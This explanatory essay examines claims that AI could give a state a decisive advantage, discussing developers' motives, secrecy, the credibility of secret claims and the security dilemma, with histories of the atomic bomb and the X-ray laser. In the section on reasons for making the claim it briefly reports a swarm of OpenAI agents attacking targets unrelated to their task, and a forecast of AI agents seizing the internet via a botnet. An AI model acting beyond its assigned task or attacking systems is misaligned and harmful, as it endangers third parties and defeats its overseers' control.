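# Claims that AI could give a nation a decisive advantage: secrecy, investment and arms races

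## What is claimed and what a developer can gain by it

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, urged AI developers to slow down, but by no more than American companies' lead over projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party. He wrote that if those projects pulled ahead, they would be "in a position to militarily dominate democracies". In *The Race to What?* (2026), Bauschard replied that Amodei had asserted this danger more than he had demonstrated it.

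People who build or fund a technology often make *capability claims*, which are statements about what it can do or soon will do. The largest of these claims say that the technology would give the state that holds it a *decisive advantage*, a lead so large that rivals can neither resist it nor catch up before the holder uses it. A *lead* is the number of months before a rival matches a given level of capability. Physicists made claims of this kind about the atomic bomb and the X-ray laser, and computer scientists made them about Japanese computers in the 1980s. The claimants usually also wanted secrecy, money, a weapons programme or a change in the rules from their governments.

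The term "decisive advantage" comes from a stricter one, "decisive strategic advantage", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced in *Superintelligence* (2014). The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* defines it as superiority sufficient for complete world domination, and adds that the level required depends on the era, since a technology that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Bostrom had in mind an AI system, or the project that controls one, as the holder. "Decisive advantage" is looser, because the holder is a state, the contest may be economic, and the advantage may fall far short of world domination. A government that could read one enemy's ciphers and switch off its air defences throughout a war would hold a decisive advantage over that enemy and perhaps over nobody else.

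The military version of the claim concerns cyberattack, codebreaking, weapons and intelligence. In *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (2026), written for the Council on Foreign Relations, Gordon Goldstein credited Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic withheld from the public in April 2026, with creating the most powerful cyber weapon in history. Amodei's example was AI-driven drones. According to Foreign Affairs' *How AI Innovation Becomes Geopolitical Power* (2026), most of the advances that matter to American security now come in cybersecurity, but biology, electronic warfare and codebreaking could be next. That same week, unpublished discoveries about encryption led US officials to urge a faster change of encryption methods.

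The economic form of the claim is that AI could speed up growth and research. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years and greatly accelerate economic growth. Chhabra (2025), in testimony to the US Senate, asked for policies that would keep the American lead as large as possible in AI and in the science and manufacturing that AI could transform within years. The two forms are hard to separate in practice because AI is a *dual-use technology*, one with both civilian and military uses. For example, a bank can use a model that finds software flaws to repair its systems, and an intelligence agency can use the same model to break into other organizations' systems.

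A claim is also easier to check if the system already exists, because anyone with access to the system can test the claim. In the summer of 2026, the US National Security Agency was testing Mythos by using it to probe American military networks and look for weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones, according to Hindustan Times' *US AI arms race*, which cited the New York Times. Forecasts can only be checked later. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He gave a time frame and described an outcome, so readers in late 2027 can judge how well the worry held up. Forecasts of *AGI*, AI that matches people at most intellectual work, and of *superintelligence*, AI that far exceeds them, are harder to judge because people can dispute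 whether the thing has arrived.

Even a correct claim about a model's abilities doesn't establish that they would change what one state can do to another. To assess that, it helps to ask, as Bauschard does, whether an advantage works outside a benchmark, defeats the other side's countermeasures, can be deployed at scale by its owner, and outlasts the next model release. A developer's tests usually address the first question and seldom the others.

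### Reasons for making the claim

The simplest reason for a developer to make the claim is that it believes the claim and wants to warn people. Amodei names two events that changed his mind about the pace of AI. Progress had sped up sharply since about the summer of 2026, as AI took on more of the work of building its successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets unrelated to its task. Someone who drew the same conclusions from those events would have good reason to speak publicly, whatever the effect on their company.

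A developer can also use a warning to argue for secrecy. If a model is a weapon, its maker can defend a *restricted release*, in which only chosen users get the model. Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, went further and argued for giving the Pentagon exclusive access before any public release. He was concerned about the *distillation* of *frontier models*, the most capable in existence at a given time. Distillation is the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one, so adversaries who can query a public model don't need to break into the Pentagon's systems. Such secrecy keeps out competitors and critics as well as foreign intelligence services. Leicht, in *Locked Down*, accepts that the security risks are real but sees Washington moving consistently towards controlled information and consolidated power.

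Some developers want their own state to be strong enough to deter its rivals. Anthropic argues in a policy paper that democracies must lead in both developing and deploying AI, and it credits US export controls on chips with part of their current lead in computing power. A recently departed US official, quoted anonymously by Hindustan Times, compared completely halting the use of Mythos to "unilateral disarmament". A developer can hold such views sincerely and also benefit from them, since export controls deny advanced chips to its Chinese competitors.

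Such claims can also help a developer raise money. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on November 19, 2026, the largest offering in history according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Its prospectus, as reported in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, showed revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of the year and commitments to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by 2036 and up to $120.5 billion on computing from SpaceX. Investors will finance commitments on that scale only if they expect the technology to be extraordinary. A claim of national importance can help a developer get other things it needs, such as government contracts, electricity and chips.

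Developers can also gain favorable rules, and the same claim can support calls for either stricter or lighter ones. In June 2026 Amodei called for mandatory testing of advanced models for risks such as cyberattack and biological weapons. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance, or of using frightening scenarios as marketing. The suspicion has some economic basis, because a large company can absorb compliance costs more easily than a small one. But developers can also cite rivalry with China to argue for lighter rules. Zhou's *The China Clause* (2026) found that Anthropic had warned investors that tighter regulation in the West could let competitors in less regulated places move faster.

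Finally, a developer has to recruit. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei wrote that many of Anthropic's recruits had joined because of some responsible practice the company was known for, and that he asked them to tell this to the firms they had turned down. Caution attracts people only if they think the technology is powerful enough to need it, so claiming that AI is powerful also helps a developer recruit.

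All of these motives can operate in one company, or even one person, and none of them settles whether the claim is true. A developer's conduct helps to distinguish them when different motives would lead it to act differently. A developer that mainly wants to warn can be expected to tell investors what it tells legislators, and to keep saying it after it has raised the money. One that mainly wants capital will tend to make its boldest statements just before selling shares. If a company seeks rules to hold back its rivals, its proposals should burden it less than them. A developer that hides a model for fear of misuse can still let trusted outsiders test it, whereas one protecting a weak claim has reason to refuse. A developer that wants to deter a rival government would publicise results that government would notice, but not the methods behind them. Recruitment is the hardest motive to isolate,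 since people who believe a warning tend to hire others who believe it.

Anthropic's prospectus can be used to partly compare what the company tells investors with what it tells the public. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi judged that the company played down the danger when addressing investors, mentioning existential risk only briefly, and that it declined to slow down unless the rest of the industry did. That counts a little against the idea that the company was using fear to sell shares, since it would then presumably have put more about the danger in the prospectus. It also counts against reading the public warnings as the company's whole view. Private letters and minutes would be better evidence than the prospectus or the public warnings, but they tend to surface in court or decades later.

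### Showing a capability and selling it

A developer or state that does have something powerful must decide how much of it to reveal. In *Conceal or Reveal?* (winter 2019–20), the political scientists Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long study this problem for "clandestine capabilities", military capabilities that need secrecy to work. Revealing one invites countermeasures, but hiding it leaves the adversary unaware of the real balance of power, so the state gets no political benefit from it in peacetime. This is the *conceal-or-reveal trade-off*. Their earlier essay, *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (2017), begins with the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which a Soviet doomsday weapon deters nobody because the Soviet government has not yet announced it.

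Earlier scholars had mostly concluded that states have little reason to reveal secret capabilities. Green and Long argue that states are more likely to reveal a capability when it could be duplicated, which makes its loss easier to bear, and when there is doubt about whether the adversary could produce a countermeasure at all.

American stealth aircraft illustrate the second condition. The US Air Force flew the F-117, an attack aircraft that is very hard to see on radar, in secret for most of the 1980s. In November 1988 it acknowledged the F-117 and put the B-2 stealth bomber on public display. Soviet engineers could not work out how to detect the aircraft just from knowing that they existed. An article in War on the Rocks counts the disclosure among the successes of late Cold War competition, in which a well-chosen revelation could make an adversary doubt its own forces and spend money badly.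 Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* uses both aircraft as case studies of the method.

A software flaw is at the other extreme, because the defender can repair it within days of hearing about it. A developer with a model that finds such flaws can still announce the general ability and keep the particular flaws secret. That gives some deterrence while giving up little, although rivals also learn from the announcement that the ability is possible and worth pursuing. *Correspondence* (Allison, Herzog and colleagues, 2020), a published exchange with Green and Long, takes up the related problem of *diffusion*, the spread of a technology to other firms and states and into ordinary use. A company with shares to sell also gains from revealing what its product can do, while the government agency that uses the product may prefer secrecy.

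Secrets are also hard to sell. The economist Kenneth Arrow, then at the RAND Corporation, observed in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) that a buyer cannot know what a piece of information is worth until he has it, and by then he has acquired it for nothing. The owner cannot simply sell it openly to many customers either, since any of them can reproduce it at little or no cost and end the monopoly. Patents and similar rights help only in part, because workers carry knowledge from firm to firm and, as Arrow noted, any productive use of information reveals some of it.

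AI companies avoid part of this problem by selling the use of a model while keeping its parameters secret, so a customer can try the product before paying much for it. However, a competitor can train its own model on the answers customers receive. This is called distillation, and it is very close to what Arrow had in mind. The disclosure problem applies fully to a new method of codebreaking, an unpatched flaw, or a training technique that exists only inside one laboratory, and to future systems, which nobody can inspect. Arrow expected a buyer in this position to judge the information by the average value of similar information in the past. That would favour developers with strong published models, because buyers would use that record to judge the models they have not seen.

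Leppälä (2013) argues in *Arrow's Paradox and Markets for Nonproprietary Information* that the paradox is overstated. A buyer can often tell beforehand whether information would be relevant, but is unsure whether the seller can obtain it and will disclose it reliably. A defence ministry, for example, knows it would like to read a rival's messages, but not whether to believe a company that offers to do so.

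### What makes a secret claim credible

Scientists usually catch mistakes by letting outsiders repeat the work, including outsiders who want to prove it wrong. Secrecy excludes most of these people, and those who remain are often employees, customers or officials with a programme to defend. Secrecy also makes countries harder to compare. Outsiders can measure an *open-weight model*, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, but not a model that a company or government keeps private. Carlos Perez, a security researcher quoted in The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*, pointed out that China operates models outsiders cannot see, so its real gap with the United States may be smaller or larger than it looks. This uncertainty leaves room for *threat inflation*, which means presenting a rival as stronger than the evidence supports, but the rival could equally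 be stronger than everyone thinks.

Three things can restore some confidence. One is an action that would make little sense for a developer that did not believe its own claim. Eleven days after its shares began trading, Anthropic announced what *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported as a training delay. According to UA.News, the company put off the main training run of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to strengthen safeguards, and moved dozens of engineers to safety and security work. Six weeks is a real sacrifice in a market this competitive, though it was smaller than it might have been because lesser research continued and Anthropic already had its investors' money. The delay is fair evidence that Anthropic takes the dangers of its models seriously, but not that a Chinese lead would be decisive.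 It also suggests that Anthropic did not expect the United States to lose its lead because of a six-week delay.

A customer's conduct can be better evidence about a product than the seller's. In the summer of 2026 the Pentagon was in an open dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use, and the Air Force had told contractors to remove the company's products from weapons software. The National Security Agency still kept testing Anthropic's Mythos. The agency has its own reasons to want new tools, but it had no reason to flatter Anthropic.

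Outside tests are a second way to check a claim. Some secrets can be demonstrated without being disclosed. A codebreaker, for example, can decrypt a message chosen by a sceptic without explaining how. For AI models, the usual method is to give outside evaluators access. Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of outsiders, from groups such as the evaluation organisation METR, the kind of access that employees have, and they had begun work by November 2026. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, asks whether the arrangement will produce meaningful oversight. That must depend on who selects the evaluators and what they may publish. The evaluators are assigned to check safety practices and the behaviour of models, not whether a model would let one country dominate another.

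The third is a statement for which somebody can sue. Under the US Securities Act of 1933, people who buy newly issued shares can seek damages if the company's registration statement was materially false or misleading. This makes a positive statement in a prospectus, such as a revenue figure, more credible than the same statement in an interview. But a company also protects itself by listing every risk it can think of, so it has little to lose by including a frightening one. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that these include "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and cites a finance professor who says that companies going public commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks. The law mainly discourages companies from exaggerating promises or omitting dangers, and hardly discourages them from exaggerating dangers.

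### The security dilemma

Rival governments read these claims too, and they may have to act before anyone has checked them. In 1950 the political scientist John Herz coined the term *security dilemma* for a situation in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe, so both arm even if neither intends to attack. Chhabra's request for as large a lead as possible is defensive from an American point of view. Bauschard points out that Beijing could see an overwhelming American lead as a sign that its chance to act is running out. He cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that Chinese leaders who believed American companies were close to AGI might move against Taiwan, or try to disrupt the American effort, before the advantage became durable.

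Researchers have formally modelled such races, which can start from belief alone. A false capability claim can start a rival's programme as effectively as a true one, if the rival's government finds it plausible and thinks waiting for proof is too risky.

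## The atomic bomb, 1939–1949

In early 1940 two refugee physicists at the University of Birmingham, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, calculated that a few kilograms of a rare form of uranium could destroy the centre of a big city. They were right about the weapon, but greatly underestimated how much uranium it would need. The Manhattan Project, an American programme that British scientists had joined, had built the bomb by August 1945. The United States had a monopoly until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb four years later.

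### The Frisch–Peierls memorandum

A neutron that hits a uranium nucleus can split it, releasing energy and more neutrons. If those neutrons split enough other nuclei, a chain reaction follows. In 1939 it was common knowledge that this might lead to a terrible bomb, according to *Nuclear Fission* (1986), a study of how people reacted to the discovery. But most physicists doubted that anyone could build one soon. About 99.3% of natural uranium is uranium-238, which tends to absorb neutrons without splitting, and only 0.7% is the lighter uranium-235, so a chain reaction in an ordinary block of uranium dies out. Slower neutrons split uranium-235 more readily, but a bomb that relied on them would blow itself apart before releasing much more energy than ordinary explosives.

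Frisch asked Peierls what would happen in a large lump of pure uranium-235. Their answer, the *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, has a technical part and a plain-language part for officials. They assumed that a neutron of any speed would split almost every uranium-235 nucleus it hit, and that it would travel 2.6 centimetres on average before hitting one. In a very small sphere, more neutrons escape through the surface than fission creates. Frisch and Peierls calculated that the two would balance at a radius of 2.1 centimetres, which gives a critical mass of about 600 grams. In a sphere well above that size, the number of neutrons would multiply by about 2.7 every four billionths of a second. They estimated the energy released before the sphere flew apart as

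E = 0.2 M (r²/τ²) (√(r/r₀) − 1)

where M is the mass of uranium, r the radius of the sphere, r₀ the critical radius and τ the four billionths of a second. Because τ is squared, a reaction that multiplies ten times faster releases a hundred times more energy, so a bomb needs fast neutrons. For 4.7 kilograms, the formula gives about a tenth of all the energy that fission could release. Frisch and Peierls put the force of a five-kilogram bomb at several thousand tons of dynamite.

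The real critical mass of uranium-235 is about 46 kilograms, more than 75 times the 600 grams that Frisch and Peierls estimated. Reed (2025), in *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*, attributes the mistake to an overestimate of how readily neutrons split uranium-235. Frisch and Peierls warned that the critical size was the one uncertain part of their argument. They also estimated that a plant with 100,000 separation tubes could make 100 grams of 90% pure uranium-235 a day. At that rate, 600 grams would take six days and 46 kilograms would take fifteen months. The error made the project look much easier than it was, and an accurate figure might have discouraged a government already at war.

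In the plain-language part of their memorandum, Frisch and Peierls called the bomb "practically irresistible" because no structure could withstand the explosion, and radiation would keep defenders from returning to their positions for days. They added that it would probably kill so many civilians that Britain might not want to use it.

Frisch and Peierls argued for building the bomb anyway because Germany might build one. They had no evidence of a German project, but the physics was public and German scientists could have reached the same result. Because no shelter could protect large numbers of people, they thought the best reply to a German bomb would be a threat to use a similar one. Separating the uranium would take months even if all went well, so Britain could not safely wait for proof. They also asked the government to keep their report secret, in case nobody in Germany had thought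 of the idea. Their uncertainty about Germany was therefore a reason for both speed and secrecy. The reasoning was sound, but its premise that Germany might be building a bomb was hard to disprove, since a separation plant might be too small to attract attention. Frisch and Peierls did suggest checks that British intelligence could make, such as looking into German purchases of uranium and the whereabouts of Klaus Clusius, the Munich chemist who had invented the separation method they thought best.

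Neither man had a commercial interest in the idea. As refugees, they could not sit on the committee that examined it, though its chairman, the physicist George Thomson, brought them in as consultants. The members included James Chadwick, who had discovered the neutron, so although they worked in secret, they were well able to find mistakes in the claim. The committee's 1941 Maud Report concluded that a bomb was feasible, and it influenced the American programme.

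### Withholding papers, and what the silence gave away

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and wanted secrecy from then on. Weart, in *Scientists with a Secret* (1976), reconstructed his campaign from letters and interviews. Szilard patented his ideas and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret, which led British physicists to suspect he was after money. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, replied "Nuts!" when Szilard told him in early 1939 that they should keep work on fission secret.

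That February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, later Joliot-Curie, who led the French research, warning that uranium bombs would be dangerous "particularly in the hands of certain governments". Joliot did not reply, and in March his group published evidence that fission releases neutrons. It had not yet published the number, which mattered because a chain reaction needs more than one per fission. On March 31 Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a plan. Physicists would still send papers to journals, to establish who had discovered what, but the journals would delay printing them. Authors would share their manuscripts with laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark. Two prominent British physicists promised their support.

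Joliot answered that he had studied the question and favoured publishing. He believed in open science and, as Weart explains, he thought a bomb was many years away. Nuclear power seemed much closer, and his group might have trouble raising money for it if others published first. He also doubted that everyone would keep a pact that, as far as he knew, came from two refugees on the fringes of physics at Columbia. Later in April he wrote to Szilard that he accepted the principle, but that an agreement would work only if it covered every laboratory able to study the question.

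On April 22 the French group published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). In response, Thomson decided to warn the British government, and in Germany one physicist wrote to the education ministry and two others to the War Office. The paper may also have prompted early Soviet proposals. Open publication thus helped start official research in at least two countries that were soon at war with each other.

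Szilard had more success in 1940. Fermi's measurements had shown that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it a good material for slowing them in a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep the result secret, but a senior colleague, George Pegram, persuaded him to withhold it. That June two Berkeley physicists published an important step towards plutonium, the other material that can fuel a bomb. Other scientists protested, and Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin got journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee of physicists, who decided which ones to hold back. The US government took no part in this. German scientists later measured carbon's absorption themselves, wrongly concluded that it was too high, and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart thinks that publishing Fermi's measurement might conceivably have changed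 the course of the war.

But the missing papers could also alert outsiders to the secret work. Georgy Flyorov, a young Soviet physicist serving in the armed forces, looked for foreign research on uranium and noticed that the articles had stopped. According to the encyclopedia entry *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich*, he inferred that the work had become a secret military project and that other countries were building a bomb. In 1942 he wrote to Sergei Kaftanov, the official responsible for science on the State Defence Committee, that the first state to build one would be able to dictate its terms to the world. He also wrote to Stalin. Breit's committee had let some harmless papers through, but a specialist could still tell that others were missing. *Loose Talk* (Shapin, 2021), a review of a history of nuclear secrecy, opens with a fictional civil servant's joke that anyone with a secret should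 hide the fact that he has one.

It is less certain how much Flyorov's inference mattered. Stalin may never have seen the letter, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov*. In a 1995 review of David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* for The New York Review of Books, Peierls was unsure that the letter would have been enough by itself. He noted that Soviet intelligence had also obtained a copy of the Maud Report. Högselius and Klüppelberg's *Bomb Geographies* credits spies' reports with arousing the Kremlin's interest. But Lavrenty Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected the reports were a trick to make the Soviet Union waste resources. The silence in the journals was harder to fake, because many American physicists would have had to stop publishing.

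### The project after Germany fell behind

The German programme turned out to be far weaker than the Allies had feared. An American intelligence mission, code-named Alsos, followed the Allied armies through Europe to look for it. In November 1944 its scientific head, the physicist Samuel Goudsmit, read captured papers in Strasbourg and concluded that Germany had no bomb and was not close to having one. In April 1945 the mission found an experimental reactor in a cave at Haigerloch, in south-west Germany, that had never sustained a chain reaction. Flyorov was part of a similar Soviet mission, which also found that the Germans had not got very far. Their leading theorist, Werner Heisenberg, worked out how a bomb would explode only in August 1945, within about a week of Hiroshima, while he was a prisoner in England. Frisch and Peierls had been right about the physics. They had also feared that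 Germany was close behind, which it was not, though they had only called a German bomb conceivable.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, had joined the project for the reason Frisch and Peierls gave, to deter Hitler from using a German bomb. He left Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb, at the end of 1944, after learning that the Germans had given up on building one. Four decades later he recalled a dinner in March 1944 at which General Leslie Groves, head of the Manhattan Project, said the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. This account rests on Rotblat's memory of a private conversation, and Groves did not speak for everyone. Rotblat remembered that colleagues stayed because they were curious whether the bomb would work, hoped it would shorten the war with Japan, or worried about their careers.

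The government had its own reasons to continue. The United States was still fighting Japan, and it had already spent most of the roughly $2 billion cost of a project that few members of Congress knew about. Some officials also hoped to gain from the bomb after the war. Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), an account of Holloway's research, mentions discussions in the West of using it as a "master card" in negotiations over Eastern Europe.

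Szilard had drafted Albert Einstein's letter urging President Roosevelt to act, but he now tried to prevent the bomb's use, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard’s Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016). In June 1945 he and six colleagues in Chicago, led by the physicist James Franck, sent the government the Franck Report. They predicted that the American monopoly would last only a few years and that a surprise attack on Japan would set off an arms race. They proposed first demonstrating the bomb on uninhabited land, in front of observers from many countries. Four of the project's senior physicists, including Fermi and Robert Oppenheimer, told the government that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war.

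### Forecasts of a Soviet bomb

Groves thought the Soviet Union might need as long as twenty years to build a bomb, partly because he believed the United States and Britain had secured most of the world's good uranium ore. But in September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed American wartime science, told the Secretary of War that any country with good scientific and technical resources could reach the American position in three or four years. In July 1949 the CIA put the earliest possible date for a Soviet bomb at mid-1950, and the most probable date at mid-1953. It repeated those dates on September 20, three weeks after the Soviet Union exploded a bomb in Kazakhstan.

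Bush and Conant's estimate was much closer than Groves's, though they had no secret knowledge of Soviet work. Holloway notes in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* (1996) that the United States had very little such knowledge even in the late 1940s. Peierls recalled that many soldiers and politicians thought the Soviet Union backward, while many scientists had met their Soviet counterparts before the war and knew better. Groves was also wrong about Soviet access to uranium. Soviet officials obtained it from East Germany and Czechoslovakia, then found deposits in Central Asia, where prisoners mined it. Groves's long estimate made strict secrecy look more worthwhile, but he seems to have believed the estimate.

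Espionage helped the Soviet scientists considerably. Klaus Fuchs, a member of the British team at Los Alamos, sent them a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945. Igor Kurchatov, the scientific director of the Soviet project, decided to follow the American route, although his deputy's group had to check everything because they could not be sure Fuchs was reliable. According to Carnegie Quarterly, the best estimates are that without spying the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952, two or three years later than it did. Soviet physicists could make good use of the stolen information only because their own research was already advanced.

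Almost four years of stolen reports had not made Stalin hurry. In 1944 Kurchatov accurately told Beria of the "colossal development" of uranium work abroad and pleaded for more support. The bombing of Hiroshima did persuade Stalin, who then told Kurchatov to ask for whatever he liked. Soviet physicists also gained protection, because the authorities suppressed an attack on modern physics by Marxist philosophers. But Stalin and Beria still had a list of project leaders to arrest if the tests failed.

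The American monopoly won few concessions from Stalin. He feared that the United States would use it to impose a postwar settlement, so his negotiators took a hard line over Berlin and Eastern Europe to show they would not be intimidated. They knew from Fuchs that the Americans had few bombs: nine in 1946, thirteen in 1947 and fifty-six in 1948. The United States never devised a clear strategy for using the bomb to gain concessions. The weapon may have been decisive against Japan, though historians still dispute how far the bombs, rather than the Soviet declaration of war, brought about its surrender. The four-year lead was not decisive against the Soviet Union, even though the weapon worked as its inventors had predicted.

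Stalin did not announce the Soviet test of August 1949. American scientists detected it with a monitoring system that was ready only just in time, and President Truman made it public three weeks later. Stalin's silence fits the conceal-or-reveal trade-off, since a country with very few bombs gains little deterrence from revealing them and may provoke its rival into building more. American anxiety did rise sharply. Truman's scientific advisers, led by Oppenheimer, opposed developing the far more powerful hydrogen bomb, but its supporters argued that the Soviet Union might already be ahead. Truman approved its development on January 31, 1950.

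That fear was largely mistaken. Intelligence from the United States had interested Soviet scientists in the hydrogen bomb, but they spent years on an early American design that could not work, and gave it up only in early 1954. Holloway reports that Fuchs passed on one idea that later proved important, but nobody on either side yet understood how to use it. The first Soviet hydrogen bomb, tested in August 1953, was an original design. Truman's decision and the American tests made the Soviet effort more urgent.

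### Secrecy rules and the Baruch Plan

Six days after Hiroshima, the US Army released *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, an official history of the project by the Princeton physicist Henry Smyth. It described the scientific work, how the government had organised it, and physicists' attempt in 1939 to stop publication of fission research. Groves approved the release partly because it showed project scientists what they could now discuss and what they still had to keep secret. Peierls thought the report had also helped Soviet scientists choose between possible methods.

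Congress then made the secrecy permanent. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category called "restricted data", which covered information about making atomic weapons, producing their fuel and using that fuel for power. *A Tale of Openness and Secrecy* (Wellerstein, 2012) calls the category new and sweeping. The information was secret from the moment anyone thought of it until the new Atomic Energy Commission released it. Nine young physicists wrote a manuscript to show that scientific secrecy was futile. The act also cut off most nuclear cooperation with Britain, which built its own bomb and tested it in 1952.

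In June 1946 the United States offered to give up its monopoly. Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Truman had appointed, presented a plan to the United Nations for an international authority to control uranium and all dangerous nuclear work. No country would be able to veto the punishment of violators, and the United States would surrender its bombs only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the weapons banned and destroyed first, and the two sides never agreed.

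Scholars explain the plan's failure in several ways. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons about AI from nuclear history. One of them, by Boudreaux and colleagues, concludes that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance. Another, by Zaidi and Dafoe, blames growing US–Soviet hostility, concerns about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics. Holloway's research suggests that better terms would not have helped, because Stalin wanted his own bomb regardless. Holloway also doubts that telling Stalin about the project before Hiroshima would have changed this.

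The timing supports Holloway, since Stalin had ordered a crash programme ten months before Baruch spoke. But it does not show that Stalin would have refused to give the programme up in a later deal. The American terms did not test that, because they asked the Soviet Union to accept inspection and stop its own work while the United States still had bombs. Boudreaux and colleagues contrast this with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which they think became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other.

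### How far the comparison with AI holds

People who want a "Manhattan Project" for AI, or who want to deter rivals by threatening to sabotage their AI projects, draw on this history. The comparison is most useful for thinking about secrecy. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose work Hatz reviews, argues that even an AI project as well guarded as Los Alamos would leak its key ideas, so rivals would stay close behind. He concludes that developers should not postpone safety research until just before they reach powerful AI, because they would have little time for it then.

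An atomic bomb has one main use, and after Hiroshima every government could see what it did. AI is a general technology, more like electricity, and its military value depends on how well armed forces fit it into thousands of tasks. No single test could show that one country's AI had become decisive. Hatz also notes that governments do not agree about the dangers of AI as they did about those of the bomb after 1945.

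The bomb and frontier AI also differ in who owns them. The American government paid for the bomb, owned it and was its only customer, so Groves did not have to attract investors and could keep the whole project out of the newspapers. Private companies that sell shares to investors build most frontier models. A government may therefore have to ask a company for access to the most capable system in the country.

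The largest difference between AI and the bomb is that software is easy to copy. Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a description of the bomb, but Kurchatov still needed four years to find uranium, build reactors and extract plutonium. Someone who steals a trained model's parameters has the finished product and needs only enough chips to run it. Some researchers therefore treat advanced chips as the counterpart of uranium, since few companies can make them and governments can restrict their sale. But chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive, and once a rival has copied a model, restricting chips can only limit how widely the rival uses it.

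## The X-ray laser, 1980–1992

The physicist Edward Teller had worked on the atomic bomb and was the best-known scientific advocate of the hydrogen bomb that Truman approved in 1950. In the 1980s he told the Reagan administration about an X-ray laser powered by a nuclear explosion, which he thought might stop a Soviet missile attack. Scientists at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, which Teller had helped to found, seem to have produced an X-ray laser beam underground. They never came close to turning it into a weapon, and the tests ended in 1992.

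### A laser driven by a bomb

In a laser, some source of energy first raises many atoms to an excited state. When one atom drops back it emits light, which makes others emit identical light, so the beam grows as it travels. X-rays are hard to produce in this way because each X-ray photon carries hundreds of times the energy of a photon of visible light, and the atoms hold that energy only briefly. Hecht, in *The History of the X-ray Laser*, gives an estimate that two Livermore physicists, George Chapline and Lowell Wood, published in 1975. The excited state lasts about

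t = 10⁻¹⁵ λ² seconds

where λ is the wavelength in ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre). At 14 ångströms, the wavelength that the press reported for Livermore's first success, t is about a fifth of a trillionth of a second. The energy therefore has to arrive extremely fast. A nuclear bomb gives off a burst of X-rays intense enough to supply it.

Ordinary mirrors do not work for X-rays, so the beam has to build up in a single pass along a thin rod. It leaves in the direction the rod points. The proposed weapon had about fifty rods, each 1 to 2.5 metres long, arranged around a bomb in space. Each rod would point at a different missile, hundreds or thousands of kilometres away. When the bomb exploded, the rods would emit their beams just before the blast destroyed them.

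The range of such a weapon depends on its brightness, which is the power in the beam divided by the solid angle over which it spreads. The intensity at the target is

I = B / R²

where B is the brightness and R the distance. A beam a hundred times brighter does the same damage from ten times as far away.

By the late 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other even after a first strike. Defence looked hopeless, partly because one missile could carry up to ten warheads, and adding warheads cost less than adding interceptors to stop them. An X-ray laser would hit missiles while their engines were still burning, before they released their warheads. If one bomb could destroy dozens of missiles, defence might become cheaper than attack, and Teller spoke of replacing "assured destruction" with "assured survival". The same shield would look like a decisive advantage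 to Soviet leaders, because a country that could block retaliation could risk attacking first.

Chapline's first attempt, in 1978, produced no data because the equipment failed. On November 14, 1980, Livermore tried two designs in one underground explosion in Nevada, and both appeared to work. Three months later *Aviation Week and Space Technology* published a leaked account of the test and of the fifty-rod weapon. Outsiders doubted that a rod could deliver a lethal dose at such distances. They also asked how a satellite could keep fifty thin rods aimed at fifty moving targets when the conventional explosives that set off the bomb might shake the rods. The government kept the results secret, so nobody could settle these questions in public.

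### Teller's letters and Woodruff's replies

Teller and his protégé Wood began promoting the idea in Washington in early 1981. A White House panel heard estimates from Livermore's staff in 1982 and 1983 and concluded that the X-ray laser could not yet count as a military technology. On March 23, 1983, President Reagan announced the missile defence research programme that became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), or "Star Wars". Livermore held another test three days later, but the sensors failed. A test on December 16 succeeded.

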